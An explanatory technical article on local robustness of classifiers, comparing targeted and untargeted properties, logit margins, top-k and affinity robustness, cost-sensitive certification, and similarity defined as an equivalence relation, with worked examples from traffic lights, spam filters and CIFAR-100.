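# Targeted and untargeted local robustness of classifiers when similar inputs are defined by an equivalence relation

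## Classifiers, similar inputs and the form of a local robustness property

A classifier is locally robust at an input if it assigns no similar input a label from a forbidden set. Researchers in machine learning and formal verification use this property to state, precisely enough to prove or refute, that a small or irrelevant change to an input will not produce an unwanted output. To define it for a given classifier and input, they must specify which inputs count as similar and which labels are forbidden.

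A *classifier* is a function F that gives every input x one label F(x) from a finite set Y. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) use the example of a spam filter, which maps each email to "spam" or "non-spam". A neural network computes a score for each label, called a *logit*, and predicts the label with the highest logit. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines the predicted label in the same way. For example, if a network computes logits of 4.1 for green, 3.8 for yellow and −2.0 for red on a photograph of a traffic light, it predicts green, even though the logit for yellow is only 0.3 lower.

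### Adversarial examples and what a test set misses

An *adversarial example* is an ordinary input with a small, deliberate change that causes a classifier to mislabel it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with an illustration in which a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but gives a different label to a copy that looks identical to a human.

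The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked an image x and a wrong label l, and searched for the shortest change r for which F(x + r) = l while every pixel value stayed between 0 and 1. Finding the true minimum is hard, so they used an approximate optimiser. It found such a change for every sample they tried, in every network they studied.

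One of these networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, classified handwritten digits with a test error of 1.64% and made no mistakes on its training images. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on the training images to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors. So the misclassified inputs lay very close to the training images, but random sampling around those images missed them. Szegedy and colleagues describe these inputs as low-probability "pockets".

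The 1.64% figure was correct. A test set estimates how often a classifier errs on inputs from the same source as the test images, and adversarial examples almost never turn up there by chance. There are also too many similar inputs to test them all. If each of the 784 pixels in a digit image may move by one grey level up or down, a single image has up to 3^784 variants, about 10^374. Finding one misclassified variant refutes the claim that none exists, but testing only some of the variants can't prove it. A proof has to cover all the similar inputs at once, which requires an exact statement of what to prove.

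### The general form

The statement is this:

for all x′: if x ~ x′, then F(x′) ∉ T(x).

Here the *similarity relation* x ~ x′ means that x′ counts as similar to x, and T(x) is the set of forbidden labels. A *counterexample* is an x′ that is similar to x and gets a label in T(x). In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues give nearly the same property for perturbations, requiring the label of x + δ to lie outside T(x) whenever δ is an allowed change whose cost is below some bound. Using a relation instead of δ allows kinds of similarity that are awkward to express as a distance, such as two spellings of one word.

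Two choices of T matter most:

- *Untargeted local robustness* takes T(x) to be every label except F(x). Every similar input must then get the same label as x.
- *Targeted local robustness against t* takes T(x) = {t}. Similar inputs may get any label other than t.

Adding classes to the forbidden set or pairs of inputs to the similarity relation makes the robustness property stronger. Untargeted robustness at x therefore implies targeted robustness against every class t other than F(x).

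The targeted property is weaker, but it is useful when some misclassifications are more dangerous than others. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017), which applies targeted robustness to a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, gives the example of a car's network that labels traffic lights as red, yellow or green. Reading green as red or red as green is dangerous, but reading green as yellow may be tolerable, since the car can still avoid a traffic violation. At an image of a green light, the untargeted property rules out both red and yellow for similar images, so a single similar image labelled yellow makes it false. The targeted property against red rules out only red. A network can therefore fail the untargeted property at an image and still be proved never to label a similar image red.

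Dangerous mistakes of this kind occur in trained networks. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper, examined a network for dashboard-camera images from the Nexar traffic light challenge. Changing one pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence, and another one-pixel change made it classify a green light as red with 76% confidence. In a search over 1,000 images, excluding those the network already classified as green, the paper's method took an average of 0.21 seconds per image to produce an example that the network classified as green. The Nexar labels are red, green and "no traffic light", so the experiment could not test for misclassification as yellow.

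### The same property from the attacker's side

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, set out to bring the many definitions in the literature under one scheme. They start with an attacker who has an input x and looks for an input x\* that meets three constraints:

- *Admissibility*: x\* belongs to a set of allowed inputs. For images this is often the set with all pixel values between 0 and 1.
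- *Distance*: a function μ(x, x\*) satisfies a condition with parameter α. Usually the condition is ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ α, where ‖·‖ is some norm.
- *Target behaviour*: the model's output changes in the way the attacker wants, by at least an amount β.

The model fails at x if some x\* meets all three conditions, and it is robust at x if no such x\* exists. In the general form, admissibility and distance together make up the similarity relation, and target behaviour becomes the condition F(x\*) ∈ T(x). For an untargeted attack, the condition is F(x\*) ≠ F(x), while for a targeted attack it is F(x\*) = t, where t is a chosen wrong label, as in the search by Szegedy and colleagues.

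Dreossi and colleagues remark that non-targeted adversarial examples are easier to find than targeted ones but harder to defend against. Both differences arise because the non-targeted property forbids more labels, which gives the attacker more ways to succeed and the defender more labels to exclude.

Their scheme is wider than the general form in that it also covers attacks that aim to push the training loss above β rather than to produce a forbidden label. Their distance function may be a risk or a divergence, so x\* can count as close to x without x counting as close to x\*. Whether a similarity relation allows this matters a good deal, and the relevant properties have standard names.

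### Kinds of similarity

Suppose a spam filter should treat two emails as similar when they differ only in capitalisation. This relation has three properties:

- It is *reflexive*: x ~ x for every x. Any email matches itself.
- It is *symmetric*: if x ~ x′, then x′ ~ x. If "FREE" matches "free", then "free" matches "FREE".
- It is *transitive*: if x ~ x′ and x′ ~ x″, then x ~ x″. "FREE" matches "free" and "free" matches "Free", so "FREE" matches "Free".

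A relation with all three properties is an *equivalence relation*. It divides the inputs into separate *equivalence classes*, where the class [x] consists of every input equivalent to x. The class of the one-word email "free" has 16 members, one for each way of capitalising its four letters.

Most work on images uses a different relation, closeness under a norm. The *ε-ball* around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. With ε = 0.1, the ball around a one-pixel image of brightness 0.5 is the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. This relation is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, because two inputs that are both within ε of a third can be more than ε apart.

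### Local and global

The property so far is *local* because x is fixed and only x′ varies. A *global* property requires the same condition to hold at every x. For ε-balls, this is too strong. Gopinath and colleagues point out that it fails at legitimate boundaries, where two nearly identical inputs should have different labels.

Izza and Marques-Silva, in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove a blunter version. On real-valued inputs, no classifier is globally robust for any ε above zero unless it gives every input the same label. Any two inputs with different labels can be connected by a series of steps shorter than ε. The label must change during at least one of these steps, so the points at either end of that step are within ε of each other but have different labels. This argument requires that small steps can connect any two inputs. It does not apply to the email relation,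 because no sequence of changes in capitalisation turns "free" into "meeting".

Their worked example has a single feature. The training points 0, 0.3 and 0.4 have label 0, and the points 0.7 and 1 have label 1. A standard linear classifier labels all five correctly and puts its boundary at about 0.6946. At 0.7 it is locally robust for any ε below 0.0054. At 0.4, by the same arithmetic, the limit is about 0.29, and at the boundary itself the classifier is not robust for any ε.

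A network can be robust at 100 sampled images, and a local robustness property claims no more than that. Checks at those images don't establish that the network is globally robust, and by Izza and Marques-Silva's theorem that broader claim is false. They conclude that results declaring a network robust based on sampled inputs are necessarily incorrect, which goes too far if it includes local claims.

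### Robust and wrong

Untargeted robustness compares F(x′) with F(x), regardless of whether F(x) is correct. If a network labels an image of a red light and every similar image "green", it is untargeted robust at that image. Zhang and Sun give the extreme case of a classifier that always predicts the same label. It is completely consistent, but with ten equally common labels it is right one time in ten.

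One remedy is to use the true label as the reference. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions in the literature by what each compares F(x′) with. In the table, c(x) is the true label of x.

| Definition | x′ is adversarial when | Forbidden labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | F(x′) ≠ F(x) | all except F(x) |
| Corrupted instance | F(x′) ≠ c(x) | all except c(x) |
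| Error region | F(x′) ≠ c(x′) | all except c(x′) |

The three definitions agree if F is correct at x and every similar input has the same true label as x. Diochnos and colleagues stress that neither assumption holds in general. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits, and the true label is 1 exactly when the first two bits are both 1. A classifier that computes this rule never errs, so it has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition. But flipping the first bit of 110 changes its prediction, so 110 has an adversarial example one bit away under the prediction-change definition.

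The error-region definition is the only one of the three in which an adversarial example is always a mistake, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend it for that reason. It is also the hardest to use. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that labels for the perturbed inputs are usually unavailable. The definition also does not fit the general form, since its forbidden set depends on x′ as well as x. In practice, many people apply the dataset's label for x to the whole neighbourhood, as does *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing such properties. The resulting property is the same as untargeted robustness when F(x) is correct, but it always fails when F(x) is wrong, because x is similar to itself.

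A targeted property needs no reference label once someone has chosen t. If an engineer sets t to "green" for an image of a red light, a network that already classifies the image as green fails immediately.

### Sound and complete checks

A *verifier* is a program that takes a network, an input and a property and tries to decide whether the property holds. A *sound* verifier never certifies a false property. A program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound but useless. A *complete* verifier decides every query if given enough time. When x has only finitely many similar inputs, a program that tries each of them is both sound and complete, but with 10^374 variants it would not finish in practice. A program that tries a thousand random variants and certifies the image if none fails is not sound. On the digit network of Szegedy and colleagues, it would probably have certified images that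 had adversarial examples very close to them.

Tool builders compare their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the seventh edition, held in Lisbon. The previous year's scoring rules, set out in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), treated a false certificate as much worse than a missing one. A correct answer earned 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earned none, and an incorrect answer lost 150. Those rules also specify a property by describing its counterexamples. For robustness in a box around x, a counterexample is an input in the box with any of the other labels. A tool proves the property by showing that no such input exists.

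## Untargeted, targeted and label-set conditions on the output

A counterexample to untargeted robustness can have any label other than F(x), so a search for one can check the other labels one at a time. In the traffic-light example, if no photograph similar to one labelled "green" gets "yellow" or "red", then every similar photograph gets "green", because the network gives every input one of these three labels. This is true for any definition of similarity.

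### Untargeted robustness as a set of targeted properties

A classifier F is untargeted robust at x exactly when it is targeted robust at x against every label t ≠ F(x). Untargeted robustness requires F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ ~ x, so it rules out every such t. Conversely, if F is targeted robust at x against every such t, then no x′ ~ x gets a label other than F(x). F assigns each x′ exactly one label from Y, so F(x′) = F(x).

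The same argument works for any forbidden set T(x), which amounts to one targeted property for each label in the set. A verifier that can handle one target can therefore handle the whole set by checking each label in turn. Proving the untargeted property takes nine queries per image with ten digits and 99 with 100 labels, though a counterexample for any one target is enough to refute it.

For ε-balls, a targeted guarantee can hold for larger ε than the untargeted one because, by the decomposition, the untargeted limit on ε is the smallest of the targeted limits. If the nearest photograph to x labelled "yellow" is at distance 0.02 and the nearest one labelled "red" is at distance 0.15, the network is targeted robust against red for any ε below 0.15, but untargeted robust only for ε below 0.02.

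With only two labels, the targeted and untargeted properties coincide at each input x, because F(x) has a single alternative. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, point out that labelling a malicious program "benign" does more harm than the reverse. For a two-label malware detector, an engineer can't account for this difference in harm by picking a target at a given program. The engineer can only decide which programs to check, and would check the malicious ones.

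### Logit margins and predicted labels

Many verification and training methods work with logits instead of labels. Let r be a reference label, usually F(x), and write f_r(x′) for its logit at x′. The *pairwise margin condition* against t is:

for all x′: if x ~ x′, then f_r(x′) > f_t(x′).

The margin condition against t implies targeted robustness against t, because a label whose logit is below another label's can't have the highest one. The converse is false. Let the reference label be A, and suppose some similar input x′ has logits A = 1, B = 3 and C = 2. The margin condition against C fails because C has a higher logit than A. But the network predicts B at x′, so x′ doesn't violate targeted robustness against C.

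The margin condition is in turn weaker than untargeted robustness. If the logits at x′ are A = 2, B = 3 and C = 1, then A stays above C, but the label has changed to B. With r = F(x), t ≠ F(x) and no ties between logits, the order of strength is:

untargeted robustness ⇒ margin condition against t ⇒ targeted robustness against t.

Neither implication can be reversed for a single target t, but the three conditions are equivalent when required for every target. If A no longer has the highest logit at x′, some other label does, and both the margin condition and the targeted property fail for that label. In the example with logits A = 1, B = 3 and C = 2, that label is B.

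Checking margins loses no precision for untargeted robustness. For robustness against a single target t, it is still sound, but it can reject a network that does not predict t on any similar input. To avoid this, a verifier has to look for an x′ where t has a higher logit than every other label. With m labels, this means m − 1 inequalities must hold at once, instead of one.

For each label they want to exclude, Zhang and Evans compute a lower bound on the margin, which is the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the excluded one, over all images in an ε-ball. They describe the resulting certificate as a guarantee that no perturbation can lead the classifier to an excluded label. The certificate does guarantee this, but it also requires the correct label's logit to exceed each excluded label's logit throughout the ball, which is a stronger condition. Some of the images they count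 as uncertified may therefore still satisfy the targeted property.

### Keeping a set of labels on top

Some tasks have so many closely related labels that requiring one stable label seems excessive. Leino and Fredrikson, in *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021), mention a network that mistakes a leopard for a jaguar, and images with two subjects, where the choice of label is arbitrary. Image benchmarks already allow for such cases by measuring *top-k accuracy*, which counts a prediction as correct if the correct label has one of the k highest logits. Leino and Fredrikson wanted a robustness property that makes the same allowance.

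Let F^k(x) be the set of labels with the k highest logits at x. A classifier is *top-k robust* at x if F^k(x′) = F^k(x) for every x′ ~ x, though the labels inside the set may change order. Leino and Fredrikson state this definition for ε-balls, but it works for any similarity relation. Top-1 robustness is the same as untargeted robustness.

Top-1 robustness does not imply top-2 robustness, even though a classifier that is right under top-1 accuracy is also right under top-2 accuracy. Suppose labels 1 to 4 have logits of 5, 2, 1.8 and 0 at x, and no similar input changes any logit by more than 0.5. Label 1 never falls below 4.5 and no other label rises above 2.5, so the classifier is top-1 robust. If one of the similar inputs has logits of 5, 1.9, 2.1 and 0, the top-2 set changes from {1, 2} to {1, 3}, and the classifier is not top-2 robust. Top-2 robustness does not imply top-1 robustness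 either, because two labels with logits of 5 and 4.9 can swap places while both stay far above the rest.

Leino and Fredrikson define *relaxed top-K robustness* at x as top-k robustness at x for at least one k from 1 to K. With K = 1 this is untargeted robustness, and increasing K can only weaken the condition. K must be less than the number of labels, m, because every classifier has relaxed top-m robustness at every x. This is because F^m(x), the set of the top m labels, is the whole label set at every input.

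The traffic light can show how these properties differ. Suppose the logits at x have the order green > yellow > red, and x has just one similar input x′ besides itself:

| Order at x′ | Untargeted | Top-2 | Relaxed top-2 | Margin of green over red | Targeted against red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green > red > yellow | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| yellow > green > red | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds |
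| yellow > red > green | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| red > green > yellow | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |

Top-k robustness restricts the predicted label. F(x′) always belongs to F^k(x′), so if that set never changes, the prediction stays inside F^k(x), and the classifier is targeted robust against every label outside it. Top-k robustness is a stronger condition, though, because every label in the set must keep a higher logit than every label outside it, which gives k(m − k) margin conditions. At an x′ with the order green > red > yellow, the prediction is still "green", and top-2 robustness fails only because red has passed yellow.

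Jia and colleagues earlier proposed a different top-k guarantee, which requires the correct label to stay among the k highest logits. Leino and Fredrikson, in *Supplementary Material*, object that nobody can check this on an unlabelled input. The guarantee also doesn't rule out any particular prediction. If the two highest logits for a photograph of a green light are 5 for red and 4 for green, the correct label is in the top two, but the network predicts "red".

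### One k for the whole neighbourhood

In words, Leino and Fredrikson define relaxed top-K robustness as top-k robustness for some k in {1, …, K}. Their formula puts the quantifiers in a different order:

for all x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then there is a k ≤ K with F^k(x) = F^k(x′).

Read literally, this allows a different k for each x′. The definition in words needs the choice of k to come first:

there is a k ≤ K such that, for all x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then F^k(x) = F^k(x′).

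Three labels and K = 2 are enough to separate the two versions. Let the order of the logits at x be 1 > 2 > 3, and let x have two neighbours, y and z:

- At y the order is 2 > 1 > 3. The top label has changed, but the top-2 set is still {1, 2}, so k = 2 works and k = 1 does not.
- At z the order is 1 > 3 > 2. The top label is still 1, but the top-2 set is now {1, 3}, so k = 1 works and k = 2 does not.

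The printed formula is true here, with k = 2 for y and k = 1 for z. But the classifier is neither top-1 nor top-2 robust at x, so it does not have relaxed top-2 robustness by the definition in words.

In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Leino and Fredrikson print the formula with k chosen after x′, but they prove the stronger property that one k works for all x′ within ε of x. They state this goal in the supplement, and they choose k from the logits at x and a bound on how fast the logits can change, so k doesn't depend on x′. The mistake is therefore confined to the displayed formula, but a verifier that used the formula as printed would check a weaker property.

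Under the weaker version, the prediction F(x′) still lies in F^K(x), because it lies in F^k(x) for whichever k works for x′, and the sets F¹(x), F²(x) and so on are nested. In the example, y gets label 2, z gets label 1, and neither gets label 3. But the weaker version does not guarantee a stable set. Leino and Fredrikson want the network to be able to output a set of at most K labels that no similar input can change, and in the example neither {1} nor {1, 2} is such a set.

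### Affinity sets as a relation on labels

Relaxed top-K robustness does not restrict which labels can share the top set, so {green, red} is as acceptable as {green, yellow}. Leino and Fredrikson address this with *affinity sets*, which are sets of labels that the designer allows the classifier to confuse. Given a collection of affinity sets, a classifier is *affinity robust* at x if there are some k and some affinity set S such that F^k(x) ⊆ S and F^k(x′) = F^k(x) for every x′ ~ x. Again, the printed formula has the quantifiers in the wrong order, but the proof uses one k and one S for the whole ball.

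Affinity robustness lies between untargeted robustness and the margin conditions in strength. If the classifier is untargeted robust at x and F(x) belongs to some affinity set, then k = 1 meets both conditions. If the classifier is affinity robust at x with the set S, then on every similar input F(x) is in the top k and no label outside S is. F(x) therefore has a positive margin over each label outside S, and the classifier predicts none of them on these inputs.

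Leino and Fredrikson take one collection of affinity sets from CIFAR-100, an image dataset whose 100 labels fall into 20 superclasses of five related labels each. Let a ≈ b mean that some affinity set contains both labels a and b. Every CIFAR-100 label belongs to exactly one superclass, so ≈ is an equivalence relation on the outputs, just as "differs only in capitalisation" is one on emails. Its equivalence classes are the superclasses.

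With a partition of this kind, if F is affinity robust at x, then the coarser classifier G that outputs only the superclass of F(x) is untargeted robust at x, because all of F's predictions on similar inputs lie in one superclass. The reverse does not hold. Suppose F ranks the labels oak > rose > maple at x and maple > rose > oak at a similar input. Both predictions are trees, so G's output does not change. But {oak} is no longer the top-1 set, and the top-2 set {oak, rose} mixes trees with flowers, so F is not affinity robust. A designer who cares only about the superclass could merge the labels and ask for untargeted robustness of G, which is easier to satisfy.

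Overlapping affinity sets can make the relation ≈ non-transitive. EuroSAT is a dataset of satellite image patches with ten land-use labels, and each patch has exactly one label even when it shows a road through farmland or across a river. Leino and Fredrikson include two similar-looking patches, one labelled "river" and the other "highway". For each label c, they define the affinity set {c, highway, river}. Forest is then related to highway, and highway to pasture, but forest is not related to pasture because no set contains both. This makes ≈ a *tolerance relation*, which is reflexive and symmetric but need not be transitive, and no merging of labels into superclasses reproduces it.

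Without transitivity, it matters whether the condition compares each F(x′) only with F(x) or considers all the outputs together. Leino and Fredrikson's other overlapping example comes from an aircraft collision avoidance system with five advisories: hard left, left, clear of conflict, right and hard right. The affinity sets are the pairs of neighbouring advisories. Suppose the advisory at x is "left", one similar input gets "hard left" and another gets "clear of conflict". Both are related to "left", so the condition F(x′) ≈ F(x) holds at every similar input. But affinity robustness fails, because no pair contains all three advisories.

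Leino and Fredrikson argue that an attacker who can only choose among plausible labels does little harm. That seems right for a patch that shows both a road and a river. However, the affinity sets apply to every patch, including one that shows only forest. At such a patch the property still excludes seven labels, but an attacker can change the prediction to "highway" or "river" without violating it. That is a serious gap if the classifier is meant to map roads. The choice of affinity sets depends on how the classifier will be used, and it has no mathematical check. Certification does not provide one either, because the networks Leino and Fredrikson build certify affinity robustness only for the sets that someone has given them.

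### Costs for individual confusions

If an affinity set allows the classifier's label to change from a to b, it also allows a change from b to a. Zhang and Evans instead use a *cost matrix*, which can treat the two directions differently. The entry C(j, t) is the harm done when an attacker makes the classifier assign label t to an input whose correct label is j.

In the simplest case, every entry of the matrix C is 0 or 1. The forbidden labels for an input with correct label j are then those with C(j, t) = 1, so each row of the matrix lists the targeted properties for one correct label. Zhang and Evans call an image *certified cost-sensitive robust* if their lower bound on the logit margin is at least zero for every forbidden label. Their *cost-sensitive robust error* is the share of images without this certificate, among images whose correct label has at least one forbidden label. This error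 is an upper bound on the share of these images that an attacker could exploit, since an image without a certificate may still have no counterexample.

A cost matrix can forbid a change from "malicious" to "benign" and allow the reverse, which a collection of affinity sets can't express. Affinity sets can allow "left" to change to either "hard left" or "clear of conflict" while forbidding those two labels from occurring in the same neighbourhood. A matrix that allows both changes can't add that restriction.

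Zhang and Evans also train networks to satisfy the matrix. Their training objective is the usual classification loss plus a penalty, and for an image with correct label j the penalty is proportional to

log(1 + Σ C(j, t) · exp(−J_t)),

where the sum runs over the labels t with a positive cost and J_t is the lower bound on the margin over t. A large positive J_t contributes almost nothing. As J_t becomes negative, the penalty grows. Confusions with zero cost contribute nothing, however badly the network does on them.

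They compared these networks with a baseline trained with the same kind of certificate against all confusions equally. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, images counted as similar if no pixel differed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline misclassified 3.39% of test images, and the certificate for untargeted robustness failed on 13.80%. The failure rate varied widely between individual confusions. The certificate against label 9 failed on 0.26% of the 1s, while the certificate against label 4 failed on about 10% of the 9s. On CIFAR-10, which has images of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the limit was 2/255 per pixel. The percentages in the table are cost-sensitive robust errors.

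| Dataset | Confusions with a cost | Baseline | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 to 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST | any other digit to 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| MNIST | 8 to any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| MNIST | any even digit to any other digit | 13.13% | 9.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | frog to bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | any other label to ship | 9.42% | 3.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | dog to any other label | 57.20% | 28.90% |

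The number of images not certified against misclassification as the digit 1 fell from 198 to 12. Ordinary accuracy barely fell on MNIST, where the cost-sensitive networks had classification errors of 2.49% to 3.52% across the 0-or-1 tasks. On CIFAR-10 their classification error was below the baseline's 31.80% on every task. Robustness generally improved most when few confusions had a cost, as one would expect if robust training divides a limited capacity among the pairs it has to separate. Protecting all the even digits against every confusion improved robustness much less than protecting 4 against misclassification as 9.

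These gains are on the chosen confusions. The robust errors in the table don't count other confusions, and the training penalty doesn't discourage them. Zhang and Evans also say that MNIST and CIFAR-10 are toy datasets with no obvious cost matrix, so the matrices illustrate the method and do not come from a real security problem.

The entries can also be real numbers. As a loose model of cheque forgery, Zhang and Evans set the cost of turning a digit i into a larger digit j to (j − i)², with no cost for turning it into a smaller one. For each image, they add up the costs of all the confusions without a certificate, and they call the average over images the *robust cost*. Cost-sensitive training reduced it from 2.245 to 0.947. The sum for an image can exceed the damage from any single attack. If every certificate fails for an image of a 0, the image contributes 1 + 4 + … + 81 = 285, but a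 forger can turn that 0 into only one other digit, at a cost of at most 81. Taking the largest of these costs for each image, instead of the sum, would measure the worst single attack.

### Allowing a small share of errors

A single counterexample violates a targeted or untargeted property at x. *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2019) defines versions that tolerate a small share of errors. It uses *epistemic logic*, the logic of knowledge, in which Kφ means that φ is known. Kφ is true if φ holds in every situation that the observer can't tell apart from the actual one. Each situation here is a test dataset, so Kφ requires φ to hold for every dataset close to the actual one. In the journal version, *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020), two datasets are close if one can be turned into the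 other without moving any input further than ε.

Kawamoto's first attempt at targeted robustness says that if a photograph shows a panda, then after any allowed perturbation the classifier labels it "gibbon" with probability zero. Kawamoto rejects this for two reasons. It leaves no room for a negligible rate of error, and it counts against the classifier even when a shift, rescaling or rotation has left an image that a human no longer recognises as a panda. The revised version moves the panda condition inside K:

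K(the input shows a panda ⊃ the probability of the label "gibbon" is at most δ).

The symbol ⊃ restricts the probability to inputs that meet the condition on its left. In every nearby dataset, at most a share δ of the images that a human still recognises as pandas may get the label "gibbon". The non-targeted version requires at least a share 1 − δ of those images to get the label "panda". The condition uses the true label of x′ instead of the true label of x, which is also how Diochnos and colleagues' error-region definition differs from their corrupted-instance definition.

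The 2020 paper also defines the condition in words, using the probability of a wrong label at any one perturbed input. For a deterministic classifier that probability is either 0 or 1, so any δ below 1 would have the same effect as δ = 0. The logical formula takes the share over a whole dataset, so δ matters there. The formula therefore describes the classifier's behavior on a collection of inputs, and it can hold even if some individual panda photographs have counterexamples.

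Kawamoto proves that untargeted robustness implies targeted robustness with the same δ. The converse holds for the exact properties but fails here because the errors allowed for each target add up. Suppose there are ten labels and δ is 1%. If a perturbed dataset causes the classifier to give each of the nine wrong labels to a different 1% of the pandas, every targeted property can hold while 9% of the pandas are misclassified. With m labels, targeted robustness against all the others guarantees only that the total share of errors is at most (m − 1)δ. Proving untargeted robustness at δ one target at a time therefore requires a stricter limit for each target, such as δ/(m − 1).

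Written this way, non-targeted robustness is *recall* under perturbation, where recall is the share of real pandas that the classifier finds. Kawamoto notes that other performance measures also have robust versions. For a car that detects pedestrians, robust recall limits how many people it misses. Robust *precision* requires that when the car detects someone, a person is usually there, which limits sudden stops for false alarms. Robust recall and precision are another way to treat the two directions of error differently when there are only two labels.

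Kawamoto provides a language for writing specifications but no method for checking them. He acknowledges in the 2019 paper that some of the basic formulas, such as "this image shows a panda", have no mathematical definition.

### When a targeted property is the right requirement

A targeted property suits a system where the harm comes from a few labels that the designer can name in advance, and where other errors do little harm or something else catches them. For example, a malware scanner might have the label "benign" and 20 labels for families of malware. For a malicious file, the urgent requirement is that no similar file gets the label "benign". Confusing two families may waste an analyst's time, but the scanner still blocks the file. Under untargeted robustness, the scanner would fail for those confusions as well, and some of the training effort would go into keeping the families apart.

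If the scanner later starts to choose a clean-up procedure by family, the same confusions become harmful, and the old certificates don't cover them. Whoever chooses the target has to know how the label will be used and reconsider the target whenever that use changes.

A useless classifier can be targeted robust. A network that labels every traffic light "yellow" is targeted robust against both "green" and "red" at every input. Such a network is also untargeted robust, but a targeted certificate, unlike an untargeted one, does not establish that the prediction is stable. The targeted certificate has to come with a separate measurement of accuracy, which applies only to unperturbed inputs.

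Choosing a row of a cost matrix requires the correct label, which is known for a test image but not for a new image once the classifier is in use. An engineer can use the prediction F(x) instead, but the check can then miss the most dangerous mistakes. If the network labels a red light "green", the check uses the row for green, where "green" is not a forbidden label. It can then certify that no similar image is labelled "red", even though the network has already made the dangerous mistake. The engineer can avoid this by forbidding "green" at every image, but then no image of a green light that the network labels correctly can pass.

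## Similarity as an equivalence relation, and classifiers that respect it by construction

When similarity is an equivalence relation, untargeted and targeted robustness both simplify to statements about a whole equivalence class. A designer can then build a classifier that has untargeted robustness at every input without checking any of them. In *Robustness from Perception*, Mahloujifar, Xiang and colleagues (2021) proposed such a relation for images, in which two images are equivalent if they look the same to a person.

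### Images that look the same

Their relation P(x, x′) is 1 if people perceive x and x′ as identical, and 0 if people can see a difference. Two photographs of different cats share the label "cat", but P is 0 for them because people can tell them apart.

Mahloujifar and colleagues argue that an ideal P is an equivalence relation. It is reflexive because an image looks the same as itself, and symmetric because the order of the two images makes no difference. For transitivity, they reason that if x and x′ create the same mental picture, and x′ and x″ do too, then so must x and x″. Transitivity is the most doubtful of the three properties, since many invisible changes can add up to a visible one.

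They give two reasons for preferring an equivalence relation to a distance: people don't assign numbers to the difference between images that look identical to them, and a threshold on distance is not transitive. The second reason counts against a distance only if perceived similarity is transitive. If it isn't, a distance threshold matches human vision in this respect.

They measure a classifier h by its adversarial risk:

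AdvRisk(h) = E_x [ max over x′ ∈ [x] of Pr(h(x′) ≠ c(x)) ].

Here E_x is the average over images x from the data, c(x) is the true label, and the probability is over any randomness in h. For each x, the attacker picks the equivalent image on which h is most likely to err. If h is deterministic, the risk is the fraction of images x for which h gives some member of [x] a label other than c(x).

This formula compares h(x′) with the true label of x, as the corrupted-instance definition does. Mahloujifar and colleagues also require the true labels to be *consistent* with P, meaning that equivalent images have the same true label. Then c(x′) = c(x), and the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree. Consistency is easy to accept for images that look identical, because a person has no visual basis for labelling them differently. Coarser relations can violate it. If words that differ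 only in capitalisation are equivalent, then "Polish" is equivalent to "polish", and a classifier that picks out nationalities can't be both robust and correct on both words.

### One label set for each class

Write F([x]) for the set of labels that a classifier F gives to the members of [x]. For an equivalence relation, the two robustness properties are facts about this set:

- F is untargeted robust at x exactly when F([x]) has one element.
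- F is targeted robust at x against t exactly when F([x]) does not contain t.

If x ~ x′, then [x] and [x′] are the same set, so each robustness condition holds at every member of a class or at none. A single proof or counterexample is therefore enough for the whole class. Suppose a spam filter labels 15 capitalisations of "free" as spam and labels "fREe" as non-spam. The filter assigns two different labels within the class, so it is not untargeted robust at any of the 16 capitalisations.

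A certificate for the ε-ball around x covers each x′ in that ball, but it doesn't prove that F is robust at x′. The ball around x′ extends beyond the ball around x, and F may change its label there.

The pairwise margin condition can also vary within an equivalence class if the reference label is F(x). For example, a class might contain two inputs, x with logits A = 3, B = 0 and C = 1, and x′ with logits A = 2, B = 3 and C = 1. At x the reference label is A, which has a higher logit than C on both inputs, so the margin condition against C holds. At x′ the reference label is B, which has a lower logit than C at x, so the condition fails. Fixing one reference label for the whole class removes the discrepancy.

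A classifier that is untargeted robust everywhere gives one label to each equivalence class, so it is effectively a function on equivalence classes. *Common Variable Learning and Invariant Representation Learning using Siamese Neural Networks* (2015) makes the same point about networks that learn to give equal outputs to measurements of the same underlying quantity. Those networks should also give different outputs to different equivalence classes, whereas a classifier can give many of them the same label.

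Robustness everywhere still rules out nearly all classifiers. If the only inputs are the capitalisations of "free" and "hi", there are 20 inputs and 2^20 (about a million) ways to label them with two labels. Only four of these are robust everywhere, one for each way of labelling the two equivalence classes. Two of the four distinguish "free" from "hi", whereas for ε-balls on real-valued inputs, Izza and Marques-Silva's theorem leaves only the classifiers that give every input the same label.

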